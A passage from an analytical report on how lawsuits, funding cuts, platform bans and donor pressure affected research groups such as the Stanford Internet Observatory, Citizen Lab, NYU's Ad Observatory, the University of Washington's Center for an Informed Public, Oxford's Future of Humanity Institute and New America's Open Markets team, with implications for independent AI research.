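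The closure also affected research on AI. In December 2023 the observatory had reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train image generators, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. No politician had objected to this adversarial research, but the same small team also did the election work, so the attack on that work put the AI research at risk too.

### The ruling of July 2026

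Judge Doughty dismissed *Hines v. Stamos* on 1 July 2026. The fullest accounts come from DiResta, who was a defendant, and Techdirt, which sides with her, but both quote his opinion. The opinion carries extra weight because he had been so receptive to the critics' case. In 2023 he wrote that, if the allegations were true, the government had arguably carried out the largest attack on free speech in American history.

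There was very little evidence about Hines. Her material appeared in only one ticket across both projects. It was there because an outsider had sent in a list of pages, and an analyst had marked it as outside the project's scope. Facebook later restricted her group, citing its own rules. Doughty wrote, "Here, no one placed anything on Facebook's radar."

Hoft had a better case. Nineteen tickets involved his website or its accounts, and the researchers had sent some of them to platforms. The platforms sometimes replied that they were reviewing a post or that it broke no rules, and sometimes that they had acted on it or already labelled it. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, but the partnership's files contained no messages to Twitter about him in the period before that.

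Doughty agreed with the defendants that the evidence had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for saying they had coerced a platform into censoring Hines and Hoft, who therefore had no standing. The decision doesn't establish that the First Amendment protects everything the researchers did. If a company removed someone's post an hour after receiving a ticket about it, that person would have a stronger claim, but would still have to show that the government was behind the removal.

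Doughty first dismissed the case in a way that barred the plaintiffs from suing again, then changed the order without explanation to allow them to. Courts normally allow this when they dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction, but it means the researchers could be sued again.

Stanford fought the case, paid for its researchers' defence and let them publish, but did not keep them in their posts. By the time the defendants won, the group had already gone. Anyone counting lawsuits would record this one as a success for the university, even though DiResta says she lost her job because of the attacks.

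The case took 38 months, so a three-year research grant that began the day America First Legal sued would have ended before the ruling. A plaintiff can therefore stop research without winning. DiResta thinks the plaintiffs' lawyers understood this, though she was a defendant. The delay would have had the same effect even if the lawyers had believed the complaint. The University of Washington's centre faced much the same attack and survived.

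### How federal money gives leverage

Congress and private plaintiffs targeted one small group at Stanford, but in 2025 the Trump administration used research funding to pressure whole universities.

A federal agency usually awards a grant to the university, not to the scientist who applied for it. The university hires the staff, pays the bills and claims the money back. The agency also pays overheads, which contribute to the cost of buildings, laboratories and administration. Each university negotiates its overhead rate as a percentage. At a rate of 60%, $1 million spent directly on research brings in up to $600,000 more. If the agency cancels the grant, the university loses both sums but still has to pay for its buildings. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, tried to cut the rate to 15% for all recipients, which would have reduced that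 $600,000 to $150,000. Courts blocked the change.

Because the university holds all the grants, government officials can punish one department for something that happened in another. Suppose the three AI researchers cost their university $500,000 a year. The Trump administration cut more than $2.6 billion of Harvard's research funding, over 5,000 times as much. A university president who saw even a small chance of one project provoking such a cut would have a financial reason to stop it, however good the research was.

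The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025, according to data from *Nature* cited by Ithaka S+R. They also awarded about a quarter fewer new grants than usual. The cancellations fell most heavily on research about LGBTQ people, diversity, vaccination policy and global warming, though courts and agencies later reversed some of them.

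Misinformation research was another target. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if people could use the results to infringe Americans' free speech, and it terminated existing grants in the field. Critics had failed to prove in court that such research amounted to censorship, but the agency could act on much the same idea without proving anything about a particular researcher. The policy would plainly put a study of election falsehoods written by chatbots at risk, but probably not a study of whether chatbots help hackers.

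The administration has also tried to change who gets future research money. In October 2025 it offered nine universities favourable treatment in federal funding if they signed a "compact" on matters such as admissions and campus politics, and most refused. In December the National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme to fund research teams in independent organisations outside universities. There are good scientific reasons to fund such teams, but if federal money goes elsewhere, universities have more to fear from losing what remains.

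### Universities that settled and universities that sued

The Trump administration justified many of its cuts by accusing universities of tolerating antisemitism, in breach of Title VI, the civil rights law that bans discrimination in federally funded programmes. Columbia University lost about $400 million in grants in March 2025 and agreed in July to pay more than $220 million to settle. Brown University agreed to give $50 million to job training in Rhode Island. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025, since updated) lists seven settlements, the latest with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

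These disputes were mainly about protests, admissions, diversity programmes and transgender athletes, so they aren't examples of a university dropping a study to please the government. The closest case was Columbia, which agreed before it settled to have a senior official review its Middle East programmes. This gave the government some influence over how scholars of a contentious subject ran their departments.

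Federal employees have since alleged that the investigations were a pretext. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Answers Following DOJ Whistleblower Reports* (2026) describes a disclosure by a Justice Department lawyer and several colleagues. They say the government cut Brown's funding before it had properly begun to investigate, and that the investigators then found no violation. They also quote a health department official saying that "the goal is compliance, but pulling money is the tool". The Democrats who released these claims oppose the administration, and the disclosure covers only what a few employees saw. If it is accurate, obeying the law would not have protected Brown.

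Harvard refused the Trump administration's demands for changes to its governance and policies, and sued in April 2025. That September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the administration's cuts to Harvard's research funding were illegal retaliation. She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). Her ruling restored the funding, and the government appealed.

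The appeal court heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that Harvard's complaint was really a contract dispute, which only the Court of Federal Claims could decide. The three judges seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). But in a preliminary ruling in a different case in August 2025, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court favoured sending disputes over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims.

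The choice of court matters a great deal to researchers because the Court of Federal Claims can make the government pay what it owes under a contract, but generally can't order an agency to keep funding a project. Harvard, with an endowment of more than $50 billion, can wait years for the money, but a research assistant whose salary comes from the cancelled grant can't.

Other universities have become bolder since 2025. In July 2026, Brown and 35 other colleges and universities filed a brief supporting Harvard, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown among universities to back Harvard lawsuit against federal research funding cuts* (2026). Brown had reached its own settlement a year earlier. Signing a brief with 35 others is much safer than suing alone, so the brief is weak evidence of how Brown would behave if officials threatened it again.

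Researchers have sometimes gone to court without their employer. Scientists at the University of California sued over their cancelled grants and in June 2025 won an order restoring many of them while the case continued. Two unions that represent academics sued over Columbia's grants and failed, because the judge held that they had no standing and Columbia had not joined them. Some researchers can therefore sue on their own, but the university holds the grants and usually has the clearest standing to sue.

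### What researchers say they avoid

Most researchers never face a subpoena or a cancelled grant, but they may still change what they study. In the Ithaka S+R survey, 20% of American academics said they had avoided topics because of state laws or policies. About 8% said the government had cancelled one of their federal grants in 2025, counting grants it later restored. And 11% said restrictions on their research had led them to look for academic jobs in another state or country, or to try to leave academia.

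The survey mainly concerned laws on race, gender and similar subjects. By late 2025, 21 states had laws or policies limiting how universities could teach such topics, and some also covered immigration, foreign relations or climate change. In those states 48% of respondents said the laws limited their freedom to do research, compared with the 29% who had avoided a topic. These laws are largely about teaching, so they seem to have affected research they did not directly regulate. A state law on what public universities may teach about AI could affect research in the same way.

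Ithaka S+R also reports that state laws had affected the research of 66% of respondents at public universities in those states. That figure includes everyone who agreed with at least one of four statements, one of which was only that the state had passed laws limiting their ability to do research. A much smaller share had dropped a topic.

The survey can't show how many AI researchers avoid adversarial work. Its question about avoided topics covered only state laws, not AI companies or federal agencies. Only 73 respondents were computer scientists, so the results are consistent with their being anywhere from roughly half to twice as likely as social scientists to avoid topics. People who had lost a grant also had more reason to reply.

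Its findings about university leaders are more useful here, because the same leaders would decide whether to back an AI project. Respondents at doctoral universities, where most academic AI research takes place, were less confident than those at undergraduate colleges that their leaders would speak up for their freedom to do research. On the five-point scale, they rated presidents 0.6 points lower and governing boards 0.73 points lower.

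## Why do some universities give way and others hold firm?

University managers can stop a sound project even if they have nothing against the research and nobody has told them to stop it, because the university may lose far more by publishing the work than it gains from the project. Yet some universities have kept their researchers on through lawsuits, congressional investigations and a ban by Facebook, so potential losses can't be the whole explanation.

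### What a single report could cost

Suppose researchers at a British university are about to publish a report on a foreign company that sells face-recognition cameras to the police. The managers see a 5% chance that the company will sue, which would cost £3 million in legal fees and damages, and a 20% chance that the company's government will discourage its students from coming, which would cost £2 million in tuition fees. (All figures are invented.) Multiplying each loss by its chance gives its expected cost, meaning the average loss if the university faced the same choice many times. That is £150,000 for the lawsuit and £400,000 for the tuition fees, or £550,000 in total, while the research grant brings in £60,000 of overhead.

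On these figures, the university can expect to lose about nine pounds for every pound it earns. Without the foreign government, it would still expect to lose £150,000 and earn only £60,000. The chance of a lawsuit would have to fall below 2% before the project paid for itself.

The report may still be well worth publishing. Suppose it persuades police forces not to spend £5 million on cameras that misidentify people. Taxpayers gain, and so do the people the police would have wrongly arrested, but none of them pays the university. A finance director who counted only the university's gains and losses would not publish the report, even though publishing it would do more good than harm overall. Universities do a lot of research that loses money, but most of it doesn't carry a small chance of a huge bill.

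The company can also raise the expected cost cheaply, without suing. If a stern letter from its lawyers convinces the managers that the chance of a lawsuit is 10% rather than 5%, the expected cost rises by £150,000. The letter might cost the company a few thousand pounds.

The example so far leaves out the cost of giving way. If the university shelves the report and this becomes public, it may lose staff and funders, and its researchers may sue. Suppose all that would cost £1 million. Publishing costs £490,000 after subtracting the overhead, so on these figures the managers should publish only if they think the chance of exposure is more than 49%. Managers who expect their decision to stay secret will therefore tend to give way, and those at Sheffield Hallam presumably didn't expect Laura Murphy to read their emails. Giving way may also attract more threats, because other companies learn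 that letters work, but that cost is hard to estimate.

This model is useful for seeing why a change in the law, an insurance policy or a public promise might alter a university's decision. Nobody could use it to predict what a particular university will do, because the chances are guesses and few managers would write the calculation down.

### Who weighs the risks

The general counsel's client is the university. Her colleagues are likely to remember a lawsuit she failed to prevent longer than the papers she let through, so being bold is riskier for her than being cautious.

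Insurance can remove most of the expected cost of a lawsuit. If a policy covers everything above the first £50,000, a 5% chance of a £3 million lawsuit has an expected cost to the university of £2,500 instead of £150,000. But the insurer then bears the risk, and it gains nothing from the research. When Sheffield Hallam's insurers withdrew libel cover from a whole research institute, the university became liable for the full cost of any libel claim over the institute's reports.

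Ethics boards (institutional review boards in the US) must approve most research on people before it starts. Their job is to protect the people in the study, not the university, and under US federal rules they should not count long-range effects on public policy as a risk of the research. They can still have good reason to stop adversarial work, for example when a study collects volunteers' conversations with a chatbot and may expose other people the volunteers mention.

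Companies often escape this check. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals routinely waive ethical approval for companies' experiments, including some that aimed to alter users' emotions or voting. A company can therefore publish an experiment that university researchers could not ethically repeat, even to verify its findings.

Communications offices are responsible for the university's press coverage, and saying nothing is often the quickest way to end a bad story. Silence may be sensible for a few days, but over a year it leaves the researchers' opponents to describe the work. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, wrote in Lawfare that prominent voices had gone silent, "encumbered by legal stress and institutional pressure".

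These offices can stop a project without rejecting it. Each can ask for time to examine its own part of the risk, and the grant may run out before the last one finishes.

### Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto

Ronald Deibert, a political scientist, founded the Citizen Lab in 2001 to study surveillance and censorship online. In 2009 its researchers helped expose GhostNet, a spying operation run largely from computers in China. GhostNet had infected 1,295 computers in 103 countries, including some in the Dalai Lama's offices.

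The lab is best known for its work on spyware, which secretly copies a phone's messages and can switch on its microphone. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link offering secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He forwarded the messages to the lab without tapping the link. The researchers opened it on their own phone and watched it install Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Apple soon fixed the flaws in the iPhone's software that Pegasus had used.

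NSO could not have stopped this work by withholding data, because the lab gets its evidence from the phones of people who ask for help and from scanning the internet for the servers that spyware connects to.

The company that did sue the lab was Netsweeper, a Canadian firm that sells software for blocking websites. In 2013 the lab had reported that Pakistan's largest internet provider was using the software, according to Citizen Lab's *Netsweeper*. In October 2015 the lab published a report on internet censorship during the war in Yemen, which also discussed Netsweeper. The company sued Deibert and the university for defamation on 20 January 2016. It sought C$3.5 million plus an unspecified sum for other losses, Deibert writes in *On Research in the Public Interest*. He and the university said nothing in public for three months while they prepared their defence. Netsweeper then dropped the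 entire claim.

The company gave no reason for its decision in Deibert's account, but its legal position was weak. Deibert planned to use a law that Ontario had brought in 11 weeks before the suit, which lets judges throw out some defamation cases early if they concern speech on a matter of public interest. A plaintiff whose case is thrown out may have to pay the defendant's costs, and damages too if it sued in bad faith. The lab had also sent Netsweeper its findings and a list of questions 11 days before publication, and had promised to print the answers in full. Netsweeper never replied, which would have made it harder for the company to argue that the report was unfair.

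Deibert thanked the university for its support and felt optimistic about "speaking truth to power with the protection of academic freedom". He was praising his own employer, which had to respond to the case anyway because it was a defendant. But the university could have tried to end the case by withdrawing the report. It also evidently did not press him to drop the subject, since the lab published a longer study in 2018 that found Netsweeper's systems in 30 countries.

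Another company, the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team, had considered suing. In leaked emails, it asked a law firm whether to "hit" the lab "hard". The emails became public only because someone broke into the company's servers.

Opponents also targeted individual staff. In January 2019 the Associated Press reported that men using false identities had approached two of the lab's researchers. One, posing as a technology executive, met Bahr Abdul Razzak at a Toronto hotel and steered the conversation towards NSO and Israel. The other invited John Scott-Railton to lunch in New York, supposedly to discuss his doctoral research on aerial photography from kites, and asked similar questions. Scott-Railton had become suspicious and recorded the lunch while reporters waited nearby. NSO denied any involvement.

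The men seem to have wanted the researchers to say something embarrassing. If Abdul Razzak had made a careless remark about Israel, an opponent could have released the recording and left the university's communications office to decide whether to defend him. A university can't prevent such approaches, but it can decide beforehand not to judge a report by what a researcher said at a secretly recorded lunch.

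The lab's money has come mainly from private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, so a spyware company has no grant to withdraw. The University of Toronto is more exposed because it enrols many thousands of students from China, whose government the lab has often criticised. Beijing is not known to have threatened that tuition income over the lab's work, so Toronto may never have faced the kind of pressure that Sheffield Hallam gave in to.

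In 2026 Deibert was still the lab's director. Citizen Lab lists a keynote in May on Greece's spyware scandal, a panel in Montreal in June, and two United Nations reports to which the lab had submitted recommendations. Its researchers have also opposed their own government. Citizen Lab says they signed an open letter that rejected Canada's "National Sprint" on AI strategy and asked ministers for a longer consultation and a more representative task force.

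The lab also has allies that few AI auditors could expect. Apple and WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, both sued NSO for attacking their users. Apple later dropped its case, saying that continuing might reveal its security methods, but a court ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $167 million, a sum later reduced, according to a year-end summary posted by gm0stache. In Citizen Lab's *Ron Deibert in The Washington Post on Apple's decision to drop lawsuit* (2024), Deibert calls NSO "not nearly as formidable" as it once was. Some of the world's richest companies may support researchers who expose a spyware company, but one of them is quite likely to oppose researchers who expose an AI developer.

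### NYU and the Facebook ban

The Ad Observatory at New York University depended on Facebook, the company it studied, much more than the Citizen Lab depended on its targets. The project began in 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica offered Facebook users a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw into a public database. In 2019 Facebook blocked the extension from collecting information about how advertisers chose their audiences. NYU researchers took over the project and launched a new version in March 2020, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021).

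By then Facebook had a public library of political advertisements, but it didn't show how advertisers had targeted them. The NYU team combined the library with data from about 16,000 volunteers. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student who led the work, estimated that Facebook caught about 90% of the political advertisements that buyers hadn't declared as political. She thought that was "pretty good", but said it still left hundreds of thousands of advertisements out of the library.

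On 16 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the NYU researchers a letter demanding that they stop. The company said they could not collect data from the site with automated tools "no matter how well-intentioned", McDermott's *Facebook Takes Aim at NYU Web Scrapers* reports. The researchers refused to stop. On 27 October a university spokesman said NYU believed its researchers had a right to pursue the work, and added: "We will be working to enable the research to continue."

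Talks with Facebook continued until the following summer. On 3 August 2021 the company disabled the accounts of Edelson, her colleague Damon McCoy and others on the team. NYU called the company's obstacles "unjustified", according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021).

Facebook said it was protecting privacy. In a statement quoted in Carroll's *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (2021), it said it had tried for months to give the researchers the access they wanted in a way that protected users. It also said the extension evaded its detection systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook shuts down NYU academics' research on ads, citing 'data scraping'* (2021). Edelson replied that the supposedly private information was advertisers' names and pages, and that every Facebook advertiser must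 have a public page.

The way Facebook enforced the ban supports her. It shut the personal accounts the team used to access Facebook's own ad library but left the extension running, which is hard to explain if the extension was the danger. Facebook had also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission clarified that the settlement did not require Facebook to shut down the research, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts*.

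Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the Ad Observatory. But Edelson told The Markup a few days after the ban that Facebook had not sued, and that it would have if it had really been worried about privacy. NYU therefore seems to have faced a demand letter and a ban, which burden a host university much less than a lawsuit does.

NYU's public support was prompt and clear. Edelson and McCoy also had outside lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the law firm Ballard Spahr, who represented them "in their personal capacities", according to the institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. This can be sensible even when a university is supportive, because its own lawyers must put the university first.

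NYU could not give the researchers their accounts back. The public website went down, as did a private tool that civil society groups used to watch for hate and misinformation. Other researchers lost the data the team had passed on to them. In the summer of 2022, the team launched a searchable database of Facebook advertisements "despite their previous ban", according to NYU Tandon's *Fight over online political ads heats up ahead of US midterms*. An improved website in English and Spanish followed on 3 August, exactly a year after the ban, according to NYU Tandon's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* (2022).

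The wider project, Cybersecurity for Democracy, has since become a joint effort of NYU and Northeastern University, where Edelson is now a professor. It lists two foundations as funders and says it takes no money from platforms such as Facebook or Google. One of its doctoral students has studied how people use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

An AI company could copy Facebook's method almost exactly by leaving the university alone and closing the accounts of the three researchers who tested its model's refusals. Their university might defend them, but they would still have no way to repeat the tests.

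### Two groups under the same attack

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public is the closest comparison to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Both groups started in 2019 and worked together on the election project that Republicans accused of censorship. In 2021 Project Veritas, a right-wing activist group, sued both universities for defamation over a blog post from the project, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. Congressional investigators questioned people from both groups, and *Hines v. Stamos* named people from both. By the summer of 2024, Stanford had let most of its group go. The Washington centre had a team of about 20 working on online rumours and planned to cover that year's election, according to GeekWire (2024).

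The attack was hard on the University of Washington too. The House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Kate Starbird* (2023) records that Starbird, who co-founded the centre, went to Capitol Hill on 6 June 2023 with two lawyers from a private firm. She testified for four hours. InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* reports that a year later she told a reporter she was "literally afraid" to speak on the record about X, in case someone used her words against her team.

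Her centre also lost much of its data, and keeping the centre open was not enough to keep all its research going. Three years earlier, its researchers had been able to download 100 million Twitter posts a day, but by late 2024 they could afford about 10,000 and could no longer map how rumours moved between political groups. After Facebook's owner closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, most of them stopped studying Facebook. They took data from an outside company instead, and set up phones to see what TikTok showed users who lingered on right-wing or left-wing videos.

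The clearest difference between the two groups is who ran them. Professors founded the Washington centre. Starbird has tenure, and her co-founders Jevin West and Emma Spiro also hold faculty posts. At Stanford's observatory, neither Alex Stamos nor Renée DiResta had tenure. Stanford could disband its group by letting contracts expire, while Washington would have had to move or dismiss several professors.

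Starbird makes much the same point in *What NSF funding cuts could mean for misinformation research at UW* (Hernandez, 2025), an interview she gave just after the National Science Foundation cut funding for misinformation research. She advised doctoral students and junior scholars to keep their heads down and do their work, but told senior colleagues to speak out, because "this is what tenure is for". She expected the cuts to hurt junior researchers most, since most of the grant money pays for doctoral students.

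The universities' legal positions also differed. The University of Washington is public, so the First Amendment limits what its managers can do. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, in a case about a professor at another public university in Washington, that the amendment can protect professors' scholarship and teaching. Stanford is private, so the amendment doesn't bind it. The plaintiffs in *Hines v. Stamos* sued Stanford itself, but at Washington they sued Starbird, not the university, perhaps because state universities are largely immune from damages claims in federal court.

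Public status also has a drawback, though, because members of the public can demand records from a state university, including researchers' emails. Fox News reported that by late 2022 the University of Washington had received ten requests about the centre, and that someone had sued it for being slow to release records about Starbird. FIRE, a free speech group, warns professors that answering such requests can take hundreds of hours.

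The two groups also differed in how long their funding lasted. The Washington centre's director, Spiro, lists $12.6 million in support for its running costs since 2019. Most of it came from two foundations, Knight (about 63%) and Hewlett (25%), but the funding was unusually long-lasting. Knight's first grant, of $5 million, ran from 2019 to 2025, through most of the attack, and a second, of $3 million, runs from 2026 to 2029. Stanford, by contrast, said in 2024 that its observatory's founding grants would soon run out.

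The effects of these differences are hard to separate. Tenure could have helped Washington raise money, because a foundation may be more willing to commit six years of funding to a centre whose leaders will still be there at the end. The attack could equally have frightened donors away from Stanford, whose researchers were better known. Washington also had a separate federal grant of $2.2 million, about three times the size of Stanford's, to rely on while the foundations decided.

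The University of Washington's leaders have publicly supported the centre since it opened. The university's president welcomed it in a message about the danger disinformation posed to democracy. In June 2024, the same month Stanford's group fell apart, the university gave Starbird its annual faculty lecture award. In February 2026 it honoured her research and basketball career at half-time in a women's game, according to the University of Washington's *Dr. Kate Starbird Honored by UW Athletics* (2026). Awards like these require little of a university, but they make it more embarrassing to abandon the recipient later.

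The university also used the centre's experience. While she held a fellowship from the provost's office, Spiro wrote *Faculty Resources*, a guide for colleagues facing harassment over their work. The centre's researchers have also begun to study AI. In November 2025 Spiro and Ryan Calo, another of the centre's founders, joined a $500,000 project on the safety of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The project is funded by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of a former head of Google. Washington might have lost these experienced researchers in 2024, but it still has them to work on AI safety.

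### Do the explanations fit the other cases?

Comparing more universities helps to show which of these differences might matter.

| Host | Who led the work | Money for the work | What opponents could take or threaten | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Professor | Mainly foundations | Damages in court | Kept the lab and the report |
| NYU | Doctoral student and assistant professor | Foundations | Access to Facebook's data | Backed the team in public |
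| Washington | Tenured professors | Long foundation grants, federal grants | Federal grants, staff time | Kept the centre |
| Stanford | Staff with a faculty sponsor | Founding grants running out | Damages, federal grants | Paid for lawyers, let contracts lapse |
| Sheffield Hallam | Professor | More on offer | Student fees, safety of staff in Beijing | Closed the unit, later apologised |
| Harvard | Staff researcher | Millions unspent | Gifts, if donors were involved | Closed the project |

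The seniority of the project's leader could explain the outcomes at Toronto, Washington, Stanford and Harvard. It doesn't fit NYU, where a doctoral student led the work and the student newspaper gave McCoy's rank as assistant professor, usually a post without tenure. It doesn't fit Sheffield Hallam either, where Murphy was a professor. Her post gave her time to obtain the emails and threaten to sue, but it could not save her staff. Seniority seems to protect senior researchers much better than it protects their teams.

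A research group with no money will close, whatever its university thinks of it. Outside funding can prevent that, but it doesn't make a university willing to host the group. Sheffield Hallam closed Murphy's unit although funders were offering more money, and Harvard closed Joan Donovan's project with millions of dollars unspent.

Whether a university holds firm doesn't depend only on how much the target can take from it. Sheffield Hallam gave way although only about 1% of its income came from China and Hong Kong. Washington held firm although its engineers, as Starbird says, rely heavily on federal grants. NYU also held firm, despite its own link to Facebook through Yann LeCun, who was both an NYU professor and the company's chief AI scientist at the time. Under the expected-cost model, one reason a small exposure can be enough to make a university give way is that a manager compares the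 possible loss with what the project brings in, which is usually very little, rather than with the university's whole income.

Early public commitment has a mixed record. NYU publicly backed its researchers within 11 days of Facebook's letter and never retreated. Toronto also held firm, though it said nothing until Netsweeper had dropped its suit. At Sheffield Hallam, the director of Murphy's centre praised her research in 2021, but the university stopped it three years later. Praising a finished report does not commit a university to funding the next one. A promise to keep named people in their posts until a dispute ends would be much harder to break quietly, but none of the six hosts is known to have made one.

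The effect of the law is easier to trace in individual cases. In terms of the model, Ontario's new statute made publishing less risky by making it riskier for Netsweeper to sue, and England's Freedom of Speech Act made giving way riskier by giving Murphy's lawyers a strong argument. But England's law helped only after someone had used it. In 2024, Sheffield Hallam's managers stopped the work despite their broader duties to protect academic freedom.

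Some of the six hosts also faced much harder tests than others. NYU had to issue some statements, Toronto had to prepare for a trial that never took place, and Washington had to put up with years of subpoenas and records requests. Sheffield Hallam had an employee in Beijing to protect, and Toronto might have behaved no better in the same position.

Six cases are far too few to choose between the explanations. Senior leadership, which looks like one of the better ones, matches four of the six outcomes. But if each host had a 50% chance of having a trait that had no effect, that trait would still match at least four outcomes about a third of the time. With five such traits, the number considered here, there would be an 88% chance that at least one matched that well.

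The outcomes are also open to argument. Stanford spent millions of dollars defending its researchers. If that counts as holding firm, Stanford becomes evidence against the importance of tenure, instead of some of the best evidence for it. Harvard says it closed Donovan's project because the project had no faculty leader. If so, Harvard may not have faced any outside pressure to resist. All six cases are also well known because somebody involved told the story or released the documents.

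Better evidence could come from cases where an opponent makes the same demand of several universities at once, as Jim Jordan's committee did in 2023. Someone could list every research group that received a demand, record who led it and how long its funding would last, and check whether it still existed three years later. The list would include groups that closed without anyone writing about them.

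## Are independent institutes harder to pressure than universities?

Every host in that comparison was a university with other business to protect. An independent institute has much less to protect, so it should be more willing to stand by a report, but it also has much less money to spend on defending one.

### Why three AI groups left their universities

Oxford and New York University once housed three of the best-known groups studying the risks and social effects of AI, but none remained there by May 2024. The reasons the groups give in their own documents have little to do with pressure from companies or governments.

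The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, and AI had become one of its main subjects. In 2020 its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

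*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff read and wrote 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but the institute never spent much of it because the faculty restricted hiring.

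Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, also lists the institute's own failures. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality," he writes. He and his colleagues misjudged how their messages would sound to the rest of the university and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying monthly charges for a guest's SIM card. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter eventually reached the faculty.

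In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university later told him that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure and that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account.

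The institute's closure shows how easily a university can end a group it finds troublesome, although little of the institute's work was adversarial and neither Sandberg nor Ough suggests that a company or government wanted it closed. Oxford stopped the institute from hiring and then let contracts run out, much as Harvard and Stanford did with their researchers. The institute had made this easier by hiring people on two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg explains that Oxford can hardly dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to part with people who didn't fit. Only about 30% were offered an extension.

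Rich donors don't always get their way, as one episode at Oxford suggests. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was poorly received, and the freeze continued.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Bostrom's institute, left for a different reason. In 2021 its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at Google's DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford said he could not hold both that post and his university one, and the centre's place at Oxford depended on the latter. The centre also expected lower administrative costs and more freedom to expand. Sandberg says instead that it left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Both accounts may be true, since GovAI still needed Oxford's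 approval for some university staff to join the new organisation and so had reason to avoid criticising the university.

Oxford's decision meant that an employee of an AI company could not direct an Oxford centre. This had the same effect as a conflict-of-interest rule, though GovAI did not call it one in its announcement. The nonprofit planned to keep Dafoe as a co-leader. A reader asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee would study the regulation of companies such as Google. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, for example if it ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. It also said that its policy work had seldom judged particular companies.

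When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, Dafoe was its president and an adviser, while Ben Garfinkel ran it as acting director. GovAI now describes its board as drawn from academia, philanthropy and the policy community. So the nonprofit is further from industry than it first planned to be, but it chose that distance itself and a future board could change it, whereas nobody at the centre could have changed Oxford's answer.

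The third group, AI Now, started at New York University in 2017. Its founders were Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, and Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft's research arm. It has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, including "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". Its account of its history mentions no dispute with the university. It does not seem to have lost much of its audience by leaving, since it testified to New York's city council in October 2026.

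### How New America parted with a critic of Google

A research team inside a think tank can also be vulnerable to pressure. In 2017 Barry Lynn led Open Markets, a team of about ten people who studied monopolies at New America, a think tank in Washington. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016.

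On 27 June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement on New America's website congratulating the European regulators and urging American ones to follow. In August the *New York Times* reported that Schmidt had made his displeasure known to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. A few days after the statement appeared, she told Lynn that his team had to leave. She wrote that her decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

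Slaughter said Google had not asked for this and that the problem was Lynn's refusal to work openly with colleagues. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it funded and had played no part in the decision. As in Joan Donovan's dispute with Harvard, no public document contains a request from the donor. But the evidence of donor influence is stronger here, because Slaughter had warned Lynn in an email that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

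New America was legally independent of Google, but it had authority over Lynn's team. To Slaughter, Open Markets was one programme among many, and its work could cost the others money. A dean with a troublesome centre faces the same problem. After the break, though, Lynn was better off than most university researchers because he could take his team with him. He set up the Open Markets Institute and went on criticising Google. One member of the team, Lina Khan, later headed the Federal Trade Commission.

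### Suing over how researchers got the data

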